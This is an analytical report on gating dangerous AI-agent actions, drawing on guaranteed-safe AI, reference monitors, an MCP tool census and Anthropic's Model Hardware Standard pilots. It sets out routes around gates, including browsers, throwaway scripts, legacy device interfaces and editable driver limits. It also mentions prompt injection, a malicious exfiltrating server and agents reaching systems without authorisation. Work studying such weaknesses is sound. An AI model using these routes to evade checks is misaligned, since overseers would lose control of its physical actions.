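# Will gating dangerous actions still work as automation gives AI more routes to physical effects?

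## Gates, chokepoints and the routes from a decision to a physical effect

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a task by choosing and taking actions. It can book a flight, for example, whereas a chatbot would explain how to book one. An agent affects the world outside it through an actuation channel, such as a payment interface, a robot arm, an automated laboratory or a person it hires. To keep an agent from doing serious damage, people can train and test it until they trust its decisions. Or, without trusting the agent, they can put a gate on the channel, which is a check that an action must pass before it takes effect.

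Many companies gate large payments by requiring a second employee to approve them. One proposal for general AI agents would put formal gates in front of the few actions that could do the most serious harm and leave the rest of the agent's behaviour unverified. A formal gate allows an action only if there is a mathematical proof that the action meets a written safety rule. This scheme can work only where those few actions run through places that somebody controls, but automation keeps adding machines and interfaces through which software can act.

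### Proof as a condition of acting

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) define guaranteed-safe AI, the framework behind formal gates, as having three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, including the modellers' uncertainty. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model, or at least bounds the probability that it fails to. In their DNA synthesis example, the specification requires rejecting any sequence that could help someone make a pathogen or toxin, the world model relates molecular structure to disease, and the system has to verify that a sequence's risk of harmful use is below a conservative bound.

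A proof of safety "relative to the world model" does not guarantee safety in reality if the model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate how this error compounds. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proven safe over n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at one in a thousand, that lower bound is about 99% for ten steps and about 37% for a thousand. A guarantee about one short action therefore gives far more assurance than an equally rigorous guarantee about a long stretch of autonomous work.

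They grade each part. The scale for specifications runs from level 0, no specification, to level 7, a complete encoding of everything humans might want in every context. Hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise are level 3. The scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10, and only levels 8 and above give what they count as strong guarantees; tests and automated attacks on the system rank lower. A formal gate on one kind of action is appealing mostly because it combines a modest specification with a demanding verifier.

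*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) describes a "gatekeeper" design for putting this into practice, written for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder. People and AI models together write a mathematical model of one application, such as balancing an electricity grid, and human auditors review every change. An AI system then searches for a proof that the controller meets its specification from every plausible starting condition. A simple, formally verified proof checker tests the proof, and the controller goes into service only if the proof passes. One sample specification allows at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone is harmed who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing.

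The powerful system does not need to be trusted, because checking a proof takes little ingenuity even if finding it took an enormous amount. If the system makes a mistake or tries to deceive, its proof fails the check.

That workflow certifies an entire system for one application before anyone switches it on. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow for a verifier that approves each output during operation, before it takes effect. A gate also operates at this stage, but it checks only selected dangerous actions.

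In May 2026, Ammann judged in *Safeguarded AI*, version 2.0, that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow was less likely than before. By then, ARIA's programme had moved £18 million from machine-learning work to tools for formal modelling and proof, to be applied first in cybersecurity. A gate that a single bank or laboratory can install doesn't need international consensus, which is a reason to consider this narrower strategy separately.

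### Why gate only the dangerous actions

Verifying a general agent would require a definition of harm that covers anything the agent might do. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases. Developers could substitute something easier to measure, but a system that optimises hard for the substitute may find exactly the cases where the substitute doesn't match real harm.

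Computability theory also limits what gating can do. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) models a guardrail as a machine that stands between an agent and a computer and decides which programs may run. A guardrail is sound if it blocks every dangerous program, and complete if it blocks only dangerous ones. If danger depends on how programs behave, and some programs are dangerous and others are not, no algorithm can be both sound and complete. Such a guardrail could be used to decide which programs are dangerous, and no procedure can do that for all programs. A finite blacklist cannot even be sound, because there are infinitely many dangerous programs and the list will always miss some.

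*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) leaves more room for formal gates than its title suggests. A gate that passes only programs with a proof of safety is still sound, meaning it never lets an unsafe program through, but it also rejects harmless programs for which nobody has found a proof. Those refusals could remove most of the usefulness of an agent that writes and runs new code all day. An owner might accept them for a handful of grave actions a week.

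Many narrow actions also fall outside the theorem's terms. A bank transfer, for example, is a short record of a payer, payee, amount and time rather than a program, and a few lines of code can decide whether it stays under a daily limit and goes to an approved account. Formal verification has also worked in practice. Ammann cites verified components such as seL4, a small operating-system kernel, which withstood sustained attack by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But the effort of proof has historically scaled poorly with the size of the system, so only small systems are within reach.

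A narrow action does not always have a narrow rule for deciding whether to allow it. An order for synthetic DNA is a string of letters, but judging whether that string could contribute to a pathogen requires knowledge of biology. A rule that only matches orders against a list of known sequences can miss dangerous sequences that aren't on the list.

A simple yes-or-no gate suits orders and payments better than steering, because refusing an action is not always safe. When a gate stops a transfer, the money stays where it was. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that cutting off the controller of a moving car can be dangerous, so they want a trustworthy backup that can bring the car to a safe state. Ammann describes a similar arrangement, in which a proof covers a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller as one unit.

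### Complete mediation

Computer security researchers faced a version of this problem half a century ago, with untrusted users instead of untrusted agents. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and write their own programs on it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) recommended a "reference monitor", a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to access data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, run every time, and be small enough for engineers to analyse and test completely.

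Anderson's example of failure was the HIS 635, a Honeywell computer running an operating system called GCOS III. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own stretch of memory. This check worked, but programs had to bypass it for input and output by calling on the operating system, most of which ran with the confinement switched off. Even if the operating system is counted as part of the check, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to test completely, and several teams had already broken in. Anderson's rule was that any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standards.

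He thought a machine of the same make could still support a secure system if its users could do nothing but submit queries. The people who built and maintained it would have to be trustworthy, since any of them could plant a hidden way in. Selective gating takes a similar approach, securing a narrow activity and giving up on securing general activity. But his condition excluded users who could also write programs. It also excludes an agent with a gated payment tool and an open web browser, because the browser is a general-purpose tool with unrestricted access to the web, and the agent could use it to pay through the bank's website.

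In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder stated the principle of complete mediation, which requires a check of authority for every access to every object. They applied it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. The principle also requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. They were wary of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because someone may have withdrawn the permission since.

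Saltzer and Schroeder also advised designers to base access on permission rather than exclusion, a principle that selective gating only partly follows. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate, which people notice quickly, while a mistake in a list of exclusions lets something through, perhaps unnoticed. A formal gate follows the principle for the actions that reach it, since it refuses any that lack a proof. But the scheme as a whole relies on exclusion, because any action that nobody thought to classify as dangerous goes ahead without reaching the gate.

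### What the strategy assumes

Someone therefore has to be able to list the dangerous actions. The result about blacklists rules out a complete list of dangerous programs, but listing dangerous kinds of physical action (synthesising DNA, disconnecting a power station, moving very large sums) is more feasible because equipment comes in a limited number of kinds. Such a list can still miss combinations of actions. For example, ten payments just under a limit can have the same effect as one payment over it. A gate that keeps a running total will catch them, unless each payment goes through a different bank.

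Each action on the list also has to pass a control point, a place where one party can allow or block the actions going to many endpoints. An endpoint is a single device, account or interface where an action takes effect. A manufacturer's server or a bank's payment system can be a control point. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed in 2023 to put verified checks into the devices themselves. A gate can be placed at a control point, but a control point may not have one. For example, a server may simply forward every command it receives.

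Finally, there must be no unguarded route to the same result. This extends complete mediation from a single computer to the world at large, where it is much harder to achieve. A computer's designer can force every memory reference through one piece of hardware, but no one designed the whole set of connections between software and physical equipment or has a full list of them.

A chokepoint is a control point that every practical route to a given harm must pass through. Which routes are practical can change without any new invention. For example, paying a stranger to press a button was always possible, but it becomes a practical route for an AI system once software can find, instruct and pay strangers cheaply.

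### Counting the right thing

In reports that AI is gaining "more channels" to the physical world, "channels" can mean endpoints, control points or independent routes. Whether gates are falling behind depends on which of these is increasing. An independent route to an effect shares no control point with the other routes to that effect.

Suppose a company runs a thousand warehouse robots that take commands only from its server. The robots are a thousand endpoints behind one control point, so a single gate on the server covers them all, and would still do so if the fleet doubled. Now suppose one robot also accepts commands directly, over a local radio link that a technician left open. There are still a thousand endpoints, but there are now two independent routes to a robot's arm, and the gate covers only one of them. If all thousand robots had the open link, there would be 1,001 independent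 routes.

Whether a system has a chokepoint depends on the harm being considered. One robot is enough to injure somebody, so the open link means the server is no longer a chokepoint for that harm. It is still a chokepoint for making several hundred robots block every exit at once, because nobody can do that through one machine.

To measure change in the same way, an investigator would choose a harm, list the independent routes to it at two dates, and calculate coverage, the share of routes that pass through a working gate, at each date. Putting ten times as many robots behind the old server would not change these figures. A new direct interface would lower coverage, and a manufacturer closing one would raise it. For harms that need only one success, a single open route may be enough, in which case high coverage gives little reassurance. Evidence can still settle, case by case, whether independent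 routes to serious harm are growing faster than people fit gates to them.

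## What 177,436 published agent tools show

Nobody has a full list of the ways AI agents can act on the world, so any count has to rely on a substitute. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a March 2026 study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses the public code through which developers connect agents to other software. It covers 177,436 tools from November 2024 to February 2026. A tool is a function that an agent can call, such as one that reads a file or sends an email. The number of public tools grew about 36-fold in thirteen months. Whether that makes gating harder depends on what the tools do and which control points their actions pass through.

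### How an agent finds and calls a tool

The tools in the study all use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. *How are AI Agents used?*, the AI Security Institute's summary of the study, compares MCP to a universal plug. An MCP server is a small program that gives any compatible agent a set of tools for using a service, such as Google Calendar, a cryptocurrency wallet or a web browser. Despite the name, it often runs on the user's own computer. Each tool has a name, a list of the inputs it needs and usually a description in ordinary language, which the agent's language model reads when choosing which tool to call.

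*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent writing documentation for source code. The application the user runs (the "host") connects to two servers, one with tools for reading and writing files and one that fetches web pages. The agent collects the list of tools from both servers and sends it to the language model with the user's request. The model replies with a call to the file-reading tool, and the host passes the call to the right server and returns the file's contents to the model. This repeats, perhaps with a web page or two, until the model calls the file-writing tool and reports that it has finished.

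Every MCP call passes through the host, so a gate could be placed there, but MCP doesn't supply one. Bühler and colleagues point out that the standard leaves permission checks to the host and its developers, and that many servers run with all the privileges of the agent that started them. They describe a malicious server presented as a tool for looking up places on Google Maps. A few hidden lines in its code assemble a different web address and send the request there. A gate in the host would receive only an ordinary request to look up a place.

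Developers can label a tool as read-only or destructive, and a host could use these labels to decide which calls to check. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, started up a random sample of published servers and found that 58.8% of their tools had no such labels.

### How Stein counted and sorted them

Stein searched GitHub, a site where developers publish code, for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star, which is roughly a "like". Stein then added servers from Smithery, a directory of MCP servers, and from two curated lists, for a total of 73,338 candidates. Stein removed duplicates and used a language model to reject entries that were only documentation or unrelated code, which left 19,388 servers.

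A language model also extracted the tools from each server's documentation and sorted them by their direct effect. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it or plan, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone. Each server was labelled narrow-purpose if it gave access to a restricted environment, such as one company's interface, or general-purpose if it gave access to an unrestricted one, such as the web or a computer's command line.

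Stein had people with master's degrees or doctorates in machine learning label samples of 100 items each. They agreed with the model on 81% of the perception, reasoning and action labels, and they agreed fairly well with each other (Fleiss' kappa was 0.7, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The general-purpose label was much less reliable. They agreed with the model on 72% of servers, and kappa was only 0.3, so even experts often disagree about what counts as general-purpose.

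Stein estimated use from monthly download figures on npm and PyPI, two public registries of software packages. These figures existed for only 3,854 servers, about a fifth of the total. A download shows that somebody installed a server, but not that an agent ever called it. A company that installs the same server on a new virtual machine every hour could generate hundreds of downloads a month, while a person who installs it once and uses it every day generates only one.

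Servers usually offer several tools, and Stein counted each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. This can exaggerate how much some categories are used. If a browser server has separate tools for clicking, typing and scrolling, each installation counts as three uses of action tools, even if no agent ever uses them.

### What grew

Between January 2025 and February 2026, the number of public tools grew from about 4,888 to about 177,000, and monthly downloads grew from 80,000 to 14 million. The growth in tools is approximate because Stein dated each tool by when its server first appeared and read each server's documentation only once. A tool added in mid-2025 to a server from December 2024 therefore counts towards the January 2025 figure, while servers that disappeared before Stein collected the data aren't counted.

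Action tools rose from 27% of downloads to 65% over the sixteen months. The starting figure is based on few downloads, and the AI Security Institute's summary gives 24%, but the increase is much too large for that to matter. The rise was even larger among servers from registered companies such as Google and PayPal, from 21% to 71%. These companies published less than 5% of the tools, but their tools accounted for 45 million of the 78 million downloads, so hobbyists' experiments can't explain the trend.

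General-purpose servers stayed at about 21% of published servers, but their share of downloads rose from 41% to 50% as people installed the popular ones more. Servers that could act as well as read made up 94% of downloads of general-purpose servers.

A few servers strongly influence all these percentages. On npm, 13 servers account for 79% of downloads, and on PyPI the top 13 account for 43%. Stein attributes much of the rise in action tools to software for controlling browsers and computers, such as Microsoft's Playwright server. If the model mislabelled one very popular server, the general-purpose share could move by several points. Since the validators often disagreed on that label, the share's rise from 41% to 50% is much less certain than the rise in action tools.

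Software development and other IT work accounts for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. The download figures probably overrepresent programmers, who routinely install packages this way. In Smithery's own usage count, which includes servers that users don't download, the IT share was closer to 80%. About half of the PyPI downloads of servers with action tools came from the United States, but PyPI's users are mostly Western, so we can infer little about China from this.

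Stein also estimated how serious the tools' actions could be, using a US survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect other people and their employer's reputation and money. Most action tools support occupations with mid-range scores, such as computer systems administration. Finance has more action tools than expected from the general pattern, including servers that can make payments. The scores describe occupations rather than individual tools, and a tool for a high-stakes occupation may do only a minor part of the job. For example, Stein found medical tools that process images but none that authorise prescriptions.

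### Later and larger counts

Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, gathered 124,267 distinct servers from 17 online marketplaces and extracted 1,328,233 tools from their code. This is about 7.5 times Stein's total, but the two counts used different methods, so the gap doesn't measure growth since February. Stein relied on documentation, which may leave tools out, rather than code. Stein also excluded GitHub projects without a star, which probably removed many, since projects in the larger collection typically have only one or two.

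Tang and colleagues classify only 15% of tools as software development and conclude that MCP has outgrown its origins among programmers. Much of the difference from Stein's 67% is probably because Stein used a single category for designing, building and maintaining IT systems, while Tang and colleagues have separate ones for infrastructure, data, security, the web and artificial intelligence.

Many tools do the same job as others. Tang and colleagues sorted most of their collection into 58,915 distinct capabilities, and 74% of the sorted tools had at least 20 alternatives with the same capability. The sorting is imperfect (about 85% of the pairs they checked were comparable), but there is clearly a lot of duplication. An agent's owner who blocks one tool may therefore leave many substitutes available, but a new tool often doesn't create an independent route.

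Sending email through Gmail shows both effects. Tang and colleagues found 18 tools that do this, from different servers. Blocking one leaves 17, but all 18 have to go through Google, which can refuse a message whichever tool the agent used.

Many published servers don't work at all. Afsar randomly sampled 400 active servers of a common, locally installed type from the official MCP registry and tried once to start each. Only 48.8% worked, while 37.5% didn't start and most of the rest needed passwords or keys. Servers reachable over the internet also appear and disappear quickly. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that a July 2026 scan confirmed 464 active servers, 193 of which were missing from another scan three days later.

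The official registry grew from 16,548 servers on 14 July 2026 to 24,135 on 22 August. During those 39 days, servers that run only on somebody else's computers overtook those that users install on their own computers, reaching 49.7% of the registry against 43.6%. Download counts exclude these remote servers because users connect to them without installing anything. Remote hosting could make gating easier, since the operator can inspect and refuse calls, whereas users can modify or replace software on their own machines.

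These counts exclude tools that companies build for their own use. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about software engineering, reports that use of internal MCP servers outpaces use of public ones. Stein acknowledges that higher-stakes tools may exist in private deployments. If so, public data would understate the share of tools that can do serious damage.

### Few of the tools operate physical equipment

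Stein's classification of action tools includes "physical extensions", such as robotic arms and laboratory equipment, alongside classes such as code execution and phone calls. Physical extensions appear to be a very small class, judging by the number of tools for each kind of work. Industrial and agricultural processes account for 664 tools, energy systems for 199, and transport and logistics for 1,358. Together these make up about 1.3% of the total, and some may only look up a parcel's location.

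Stein's breakdown by occupation shows a similar result. Production, repair, transport and construction occupations account for 1,464 tools, or 0.8%. Tools for laboratory equipment would mostly come under scientific research, which has 8,989 tools, but that category also includes mathematics, weather data and software analysis. Tang and colleagues' classification has 18 broad domains, none of them for robotics or manufacturing.

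Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads, but a typical action tool in the study edits a file or clicks on a web page. The increase isn't evidence that agents are gaining control of robots, laboratories or other physical equipment at anything like that rate, though even a tool that edits files could hurt people, for example by deleting a hospital's files.

The tool counts also don't show that agents have little physical reach. A single tool could direct a fleet of warehouse robots. An agent with only a browser could order chemicals or hire somebody, yet the browser would count as a computer tool rather than a physical one. Connections to equipment may also develop outside MCP. Anthropic's separate specification for physical devices, the Model Hardware Standard, has been in research preview since August 2026, after the period Stein covered.

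### Why a browser is harder to gate than a transfer tool

Stein contrasts a tool for transferring cryptocurrency with one for using a browser. The transfer tool has a clear purpose and risk. Each call specifies a recipient and an amount, so a gate can check it as easily as it could check a bank transfer. A call to a browser tool may specify only which button to click. Depending on the page, that click could post a comment, download a necessary file, download malware or confirm a payment.

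To evaluate the click, a gate would need information about what page is open, what the agent has already typed into it and how the website will respond. Much of the software that determines the response runs on the website's computers, where the gate can't inspect it. Command-line actions are even harder to evaluate, because a single command can start an entire program, and the limits that computability theory sets on guardrails then apply.

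General-purpose tools also expose an agent to more manipulation. A web page can contain instructions to do something the agent's user never wanted, an attack known as prompt injection. An agent that can only read might repeat false information from the page, but one with action tools can carry out the instructions. A browser that can both read pages and act on them is enough to make this attack possible.

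Some agent software already treats narrow and general-purpose tools differently. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users can allow or block specific narrow tools in a settings file, while potentially risky general-purpose tools, such as those that fetch data from websites, require the user's review. Stein expects this review to become arduous if general-purpose tools keep spreading. Users who have to approve every click in a long session may soon do so without looking.

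Another option is to restrict what each server can reach. Bühler and colleagues built AgentBound, which gives each MCP server a list of permissions, like an Android app's, and uses separate software to stop the server from exceeding them. If the Google Maps server had permission to contact only Google's address, its hidden request to another address would fail. The checks added 0.6 milliseconds on average. The team also generated permission lists automatically for 96 servers and sent them to the developers. Those who replied judged 80.9% of the lists correct without changes.

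These permissions can't prevent misuse of access that a server legitimately needs. A mail server with permission to send mail can send a fraudulent message. A browser needs access to most of the web to be useful, so its permission list would exclude very little.

An agent with an open browser can get around gates on other narrow tools as well as payment tools. Stein notes that ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, a browser with the user's login, or a code execution tool with an access key. A gate on the Drive tool covers only the first route. Google's servers handle all three, so a gate there could cover them all. But Google might have trouble telling the agent from the user when both use the same login.

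Stein mentions proposals to give agents their own IDs, and suggests that developers and regulators could require human authentication for consequential actions such as large financial transfers and legal registrations. A bank that requires human authentication can apply the same check whether the request comes from a narrow tool, a browser or a script.

Counting the ways into Google Drive by tool assumes that agents stay within the access people give them. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* lists disclosures by AI companies that agents reached real organisations' systems without authorisation during tests in 2026. An agent can therefore have routes beyond the tools people give it.

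### Tools that agents write

In January 2025, 6% of new MCP servers showed signs of AI assistance within a month of their creation. By February 2026 the figure was 62%. Stein searched each project's history for lines crediting an AI as co-author, contributions from known AI accounts, mentions of AI tools, and configuration files for coding agents. Any one of these was enough for a server to count as AI-assisted, so the 62% includes servers that an AI wrote almost entirely as well as some where it may have helped very little.

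The method also misses a lot of AI-written code, such as code a developer pasted in from a chatbot. As a check, Stein ran a commercial detector of AI-written text on the documentation of 197 projects. It flagged 85 of them, and only 24 of those 85 had signs of AI in their project history. The comparison is rough because a person can write the code and have an AI write the documentation, or the other way round. Some of the rise from 6% to 62% may come from developers switching to coding agents that leave visible traces, but a tenfold increase is hard to explain that way alone.

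These servers are still public, so researchers can count them and inspect what they do. That would change if agents wrote their own tools as needed. An agent with access to a command line could write a short script that sends instructions to a bank, run it once and delete it. The script would never appear on GitHub or in a download count. Stein says the monitoring method will stop being useful if agents work like this.

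If agents write tools privately and throw them away, regulators would lose an early warning, and outsiders may first learn of a new capability from its effects. An unofficial MCP server for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024, about four months before Anthropic added a calendar tool to its Claude app and eight months before OpenAI added one to ChatGPT. Someone watching GitHub could have anticipated both additions.

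Gates based on a list of approved tools would have the same problem, since the command line would be the only tool visible to the host. A gate at the bank would still work, because the script has to send its request to the bank, which accepts it only with valid credentials.

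## A common interface for robots and lab instruments

Few public MCP tools operate machines, probably in part because machines are slow to connect. Laboratory instruments tend to have their own programming interfaces, so specialists write separate software for each combination of devices that has to work together. Anthropic says this usually takes weeks or months. On 27 August 2026 it opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a specification through which AI agents find and operate physical devices, and claimed that MHS cuts the time to hours or minutes. The project began as a collaboration with the Janelia Research Campus, a biomedical research centre in Virginia.

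### From the manual to the command

The central piece is a driver, software that translates between a computer and a device. An MHS driver accepts a small set of simple commands, mostly of two kinds. A "read" command gets a value from the device, such as the temperature of a heating block, and a "write" command sets one. The driver also announces the device on the network in a standard format, so an agent can find it without anyone writing a translator for that particular agent and device.

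To use a machine safely, an agent needs to know more than its commands. An agent moving a robot arm, for example, needs to know how heavy the arm is, which may be recorded only in a paper manual or in a technician's memory. The driver therefore lets users describe the machine in ordinary language, using tags. They can type the descriptions themselves or let an agent interview them. The driver uses the tags to generate a reference file listing what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits the driver will enforce. The agent reads this file before using a device it has never seen.

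An agent can then send commands through MCP, by typing on a command line, or by writing a code file. Anthropic recommends code files for long tasks and for anything that has to happen faster than a language model can reason. In one Anthropic test, Claude moved a laser slightly, used a camera to see where the beam went, and repeated this until it had worked out how the adjustments affected the beam. It then wrote a script that aligned the laser with a single command, without Claude having to reason during the alignment.

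Common interfaces for instruments are older than MHS. In *Model Hardware Standard*, the technology company noze points to SiLA 2, a 2018 standard for laboratory devices, and OPC UA, which does a similar job in industry. Both let machines exchange data and commands, so software could already use some of the machines that MHS reaches. MHS adds a description of the device, including its physical constraints, written for a language model to read. This lets a general-purpose agent work out how to use the device.

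### The pilots

Every result so far comes from Anthropic or from partners it chose for early access. Several of the reports describe failures in useful detail, but no outside group has repeated the work.

QuEra, a company that builds quantum computers, has the best-documented pilot. Its machines control atoms with lasers that must stay at an exact frequency. Vibration or a temperature change can push a laser too far off that frequency for the feedback system to correct, and the computer stops until somebody restores the "lock". This is tricky because the laser can appear locked at the wrong frequency. According to QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026), an expert needs 5 to 10 minutes to restore the lock, and had to drive in if it broke at night.

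QuEra gave Claude control of a test rig with about $700,000 of equipment. In noze's account, four instances of Claude divided the work. One proposed an improvement to the recovery script, another wrote it, a third ran it on the live laser, and the fourth read the log and decided what to change. They repeated this cycle hundreds of times overnight. The engineers then disturbed the laser in seven different ways, 100 times each, and ran the finished script without AI. It restored the laser's frequency lock in 695 of the 700 trials and correctly reported the other five as failures. The easiest cases took about a second and the hardest 10 to 14 seconds. The laser also lost its frequency 43 times by itself during the pilot, and recovered automatically each time.

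The 99.3% success rate came from a test rig in a working laboratory, and the script had not yet run on QuEra's live machines. The saving in labour is less certain than the success rate, because sources disagree about how long an earlier script took to develop. noze says four specialists had spent several months on that script, which worked 58% of the time. Digital Trends' *Anthropic previews new standard to streamline AI-to-machine connections* also gives "months", but QuEra's own press release (2026) says two to three weeks.

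The agent then tuned the lock by adjusting twelve settings that affect one another. QuEra reports a fivefold cut in residual noise, and none of roughly 12,500 trial settings made the laser jump to a wrong frequency. Measurements from an instrument outside the agent's control showed that the agent's settings matched a specialist's across most of the range and removed a resonance the specialist had missed. Unlike the recovery script, this tuning still needs the AI while it runs.

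Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University connected a liquid handler (a pipetting robot), a plate reader (which measures samples in trays), a robot arm and several cameras. The equipment was spread across three computers with incompatible software. Writing the drivers and coordination software took about eight hours, compared with several weeks for a typical vendor installation. An agent then ran experiments to measure how a response changes with dose, about three times faster than before. Its first run used too high a top concentration and gave a poor fit. The agent discarded that plate, halved the concentration, ran a new plate and accepted the result without asking anyone.

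Anthropic says MHS doesn't yet work with hardware that lacks a programming interface. This restriction probably excludes fewer machines than it seems to, because software that can read a screen and click can substitute for the missing interface. According to noze, the plate reader at Carnegie Mellon had no programming interface, only on-screen controls, and the researchers still wrote a driver for it.

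Genentech, a biotechnology company, had Claude run a standard test for the amount of protein in a sample. Claude found reasonable pipetting speeds for water and for a thicker protein solution, and recovered without help when the robot failed to pick up a pipette tip. Then the protein solution foamed. Buntz (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D* that Claude misread the resulting errors as software failures and kept retrying in the same well with different settings, which stirred the liquid further and made more foam. Experts had to tell it that the problem was physical and that it should move to a clean well and mix less.

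The remaining pilots give more detail on how quickly devices connect. A doctoral student at the University of Washington connected six instruments in under a week, including writing the drivers. At Janelia, running a microscope rig used to require starting seven vendors' programs in a fixed order. Adding a camera took days and now takes minutes. "Hours or minutes" therefore looks fair for adding a device to a working setup, but a complete new setup took between a day and a week.

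Tetsuwan Scientific makes software for automated biology laboratories. In one case, a camera detected bubbles in a tube that a robot arm was holding. The company's system searched the laboratory for other connected devices, found a centrifuge, and messaged the staff to propose spinning the bubbles out. Nobody had planned to use the centrifuge for this. Finding new uses for equipment is helpful in a laboratory, but it also means that a list of the devices an agent was told to use may omit some that it can reach.

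### What a check can see

An MHS driver is a natural place for a gate. A gate there covers much more than one on the agent's own calls, because commands that arrive through MCP, a command line or a code file all pass through the driver.

Suppose a laboratory has a gate that checks each MCP call its agent makes. If the agent sets a heater to 60 degrees, the gate can compare the device and temperature with a rule. If the agent instead writes a script with 500 such commands and runs it, the gate receives one request to run a file. It may not receive even that if a timer starts the script after the agent has stopped running. The driver still receives all 500 commands, one at a time, and can reject any that exceed the heater's limit.

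QuEra's recovery script already runs this way, with no model to monitor. QuEra says MHS enforces limits, interlocks (which block an action while some condition is unsafe) and emergency stops at the hardware interface, independently of the model.

MBF Bioscience gives the most concrete description of such limits in its plans for a ScanImage driver. ScanImage is a program that runs laser-scanning microscopes in hundreds of neuroscience laboratories. The driver will check the entire configuration before the microscope is ready to start, and will allow only a short list of settings to change during a run. An emergency stop will go straight to the hardware instead of waiting behind other commands, and the interface won't operate until somebody has properly set up the microscope. MBF was still testing the driver when it published these plans and had not released it to customers.

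In the only published test of the safety checks, researchers at Carnegie Mellon created six faults: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy reader, a disconnected camera, an unreachable device and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before anything moved. This is encouraging, but the test was tiny. Even if the six had been a random sample, a perfect score would be compatible with missing more than a third of all possible faults. All six were also ordinary mishaps, and nobody has reported testing what happens when an agent, or a script it wrote, tries to get past a limit.

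A driver also receives very little information about why a command was sent. At Genentech, each attempt to pipette the foaming sample was presumably within the liquid handler's limits, and a limit on speed or volume would not have blocked any of them. Deliberate misuse can also stay within limits, because mixing, heating and moving a sample can each be permitted on a different machine and still produce something harmful together. Limits in drivers are a good way to stop an arm from hitting someone or a laser from burning a sample, but they do much less to control what the equipment makes.

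One advantage of scripts for gating is that people can examine them before they run. QuEra's script is an ordinary program that behaves the same way every time, so an engineer can read and test it, and might be able to prove that a small enough script never sends a forbidden command. People would have to hold the script back until they had checked it, as in ARIA's gatekeeper design. QuEra says that its engineers reviewed every step of the work, but the agent experimented unattended overnight, so they can't have approved each experiment before it happened.

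Asking for approval can also delay work. noze reports that Claude often stopped to wait for confirmation before actions it judged even slightly risky, and some of QuEra's experiments stayed paused until morning. QuEra's team said they preferred this to an agent with too little caution. A laboratory under more pressure to finish might move the approvals to points where they interrupt less.

### Who sets the limits, and who can change them

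Several parties can set these limits. A manufacturer can write them into the driver it ships, as MBF is doing. TNW's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* describes a vendor specifying the speeds and angles at which an AI may move a heavy arm. Laboratories can add their own limits, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic previews MHS standard for AI agents that operate machines* (2026) gives the example of a cap on laser strength to protect delicate samples. Where no manufacturer has supplied a driver, whoever writes one decides what it will block. The laboratories at Carnegie Mellon and the University of Washington wrote their own.

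Anthropic's description doesn't make clear how closely the enforced limits depend on the tags. If changing a sentence in a tag changes what the driver will allow, anyone who can edit the tags can change the limit, and an agent that interviews users and writes the tags for them helps set its own limits. If the limits sit in separate code, the tags only inform the agent. Both MBF Bioscience and QuEra say agents operate within a device's limits "by default", which suggests somebody can change the default, but neither says who. noze looked for a written security model on 29 August and found none.

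A driver that handles a few read and write commands could be small enough to test completely, as Anderson required of a reference monitor. Whether it is also tamper-proof depends on how a laboratory installs it. An agent with command-line access to the same computer and permission to change the driver's files could in principle rewrite the driver's check. Running the driver on a separate computer, or under an account that the agent can't modify, would prevent this.

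Making sure that the driver always runs is harder. An MHS driver usually sits on top of the manufacturer's existing interface, and installing the driver doesn't remove that interface. The liquid handler at Carnegie Mellon still accepts commands through its older Windows software. Anthropic notes that many developers already use Claude Code to work with individual pieces of equipment without MHS. An agent that finds the older interface can bypass the driver. So the driver is a control point for that device, but it becomes a chokepoint only if the laboratory blocks the other routes to the device or the manufacturer builds the limit into the machine itself. Many industrial arms already have speed and force limits in their own controllers, which apply whichever software sends the command.

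MHS also gives each device its own driver, on a computer that belongs to the device's user, whereas a warehouse operator's server controls many machines from one point. A hundred laboratories with the same microscope would each have to enforce a limit separately, and any of them could leave it out. If the standard required every driver to check limits in a certain way, and a test suite confirmed that a driver did so, one good design could protect a very large number of machines. But at the end of August there was no public test suite.

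Anthropic decides who gets access during the preview, which makes it a control point for the whole standard. That will end when it releases MHS as open source, which it plans to do after working on safety evaluations with the preview's participants. Digital Trends reported that Anthropic had announced no firm release date, public schema or governance model. Shivam's *What is Anthropic's MHS and why does it matter for Physical AI* still described it as a gated preview on 1 September.

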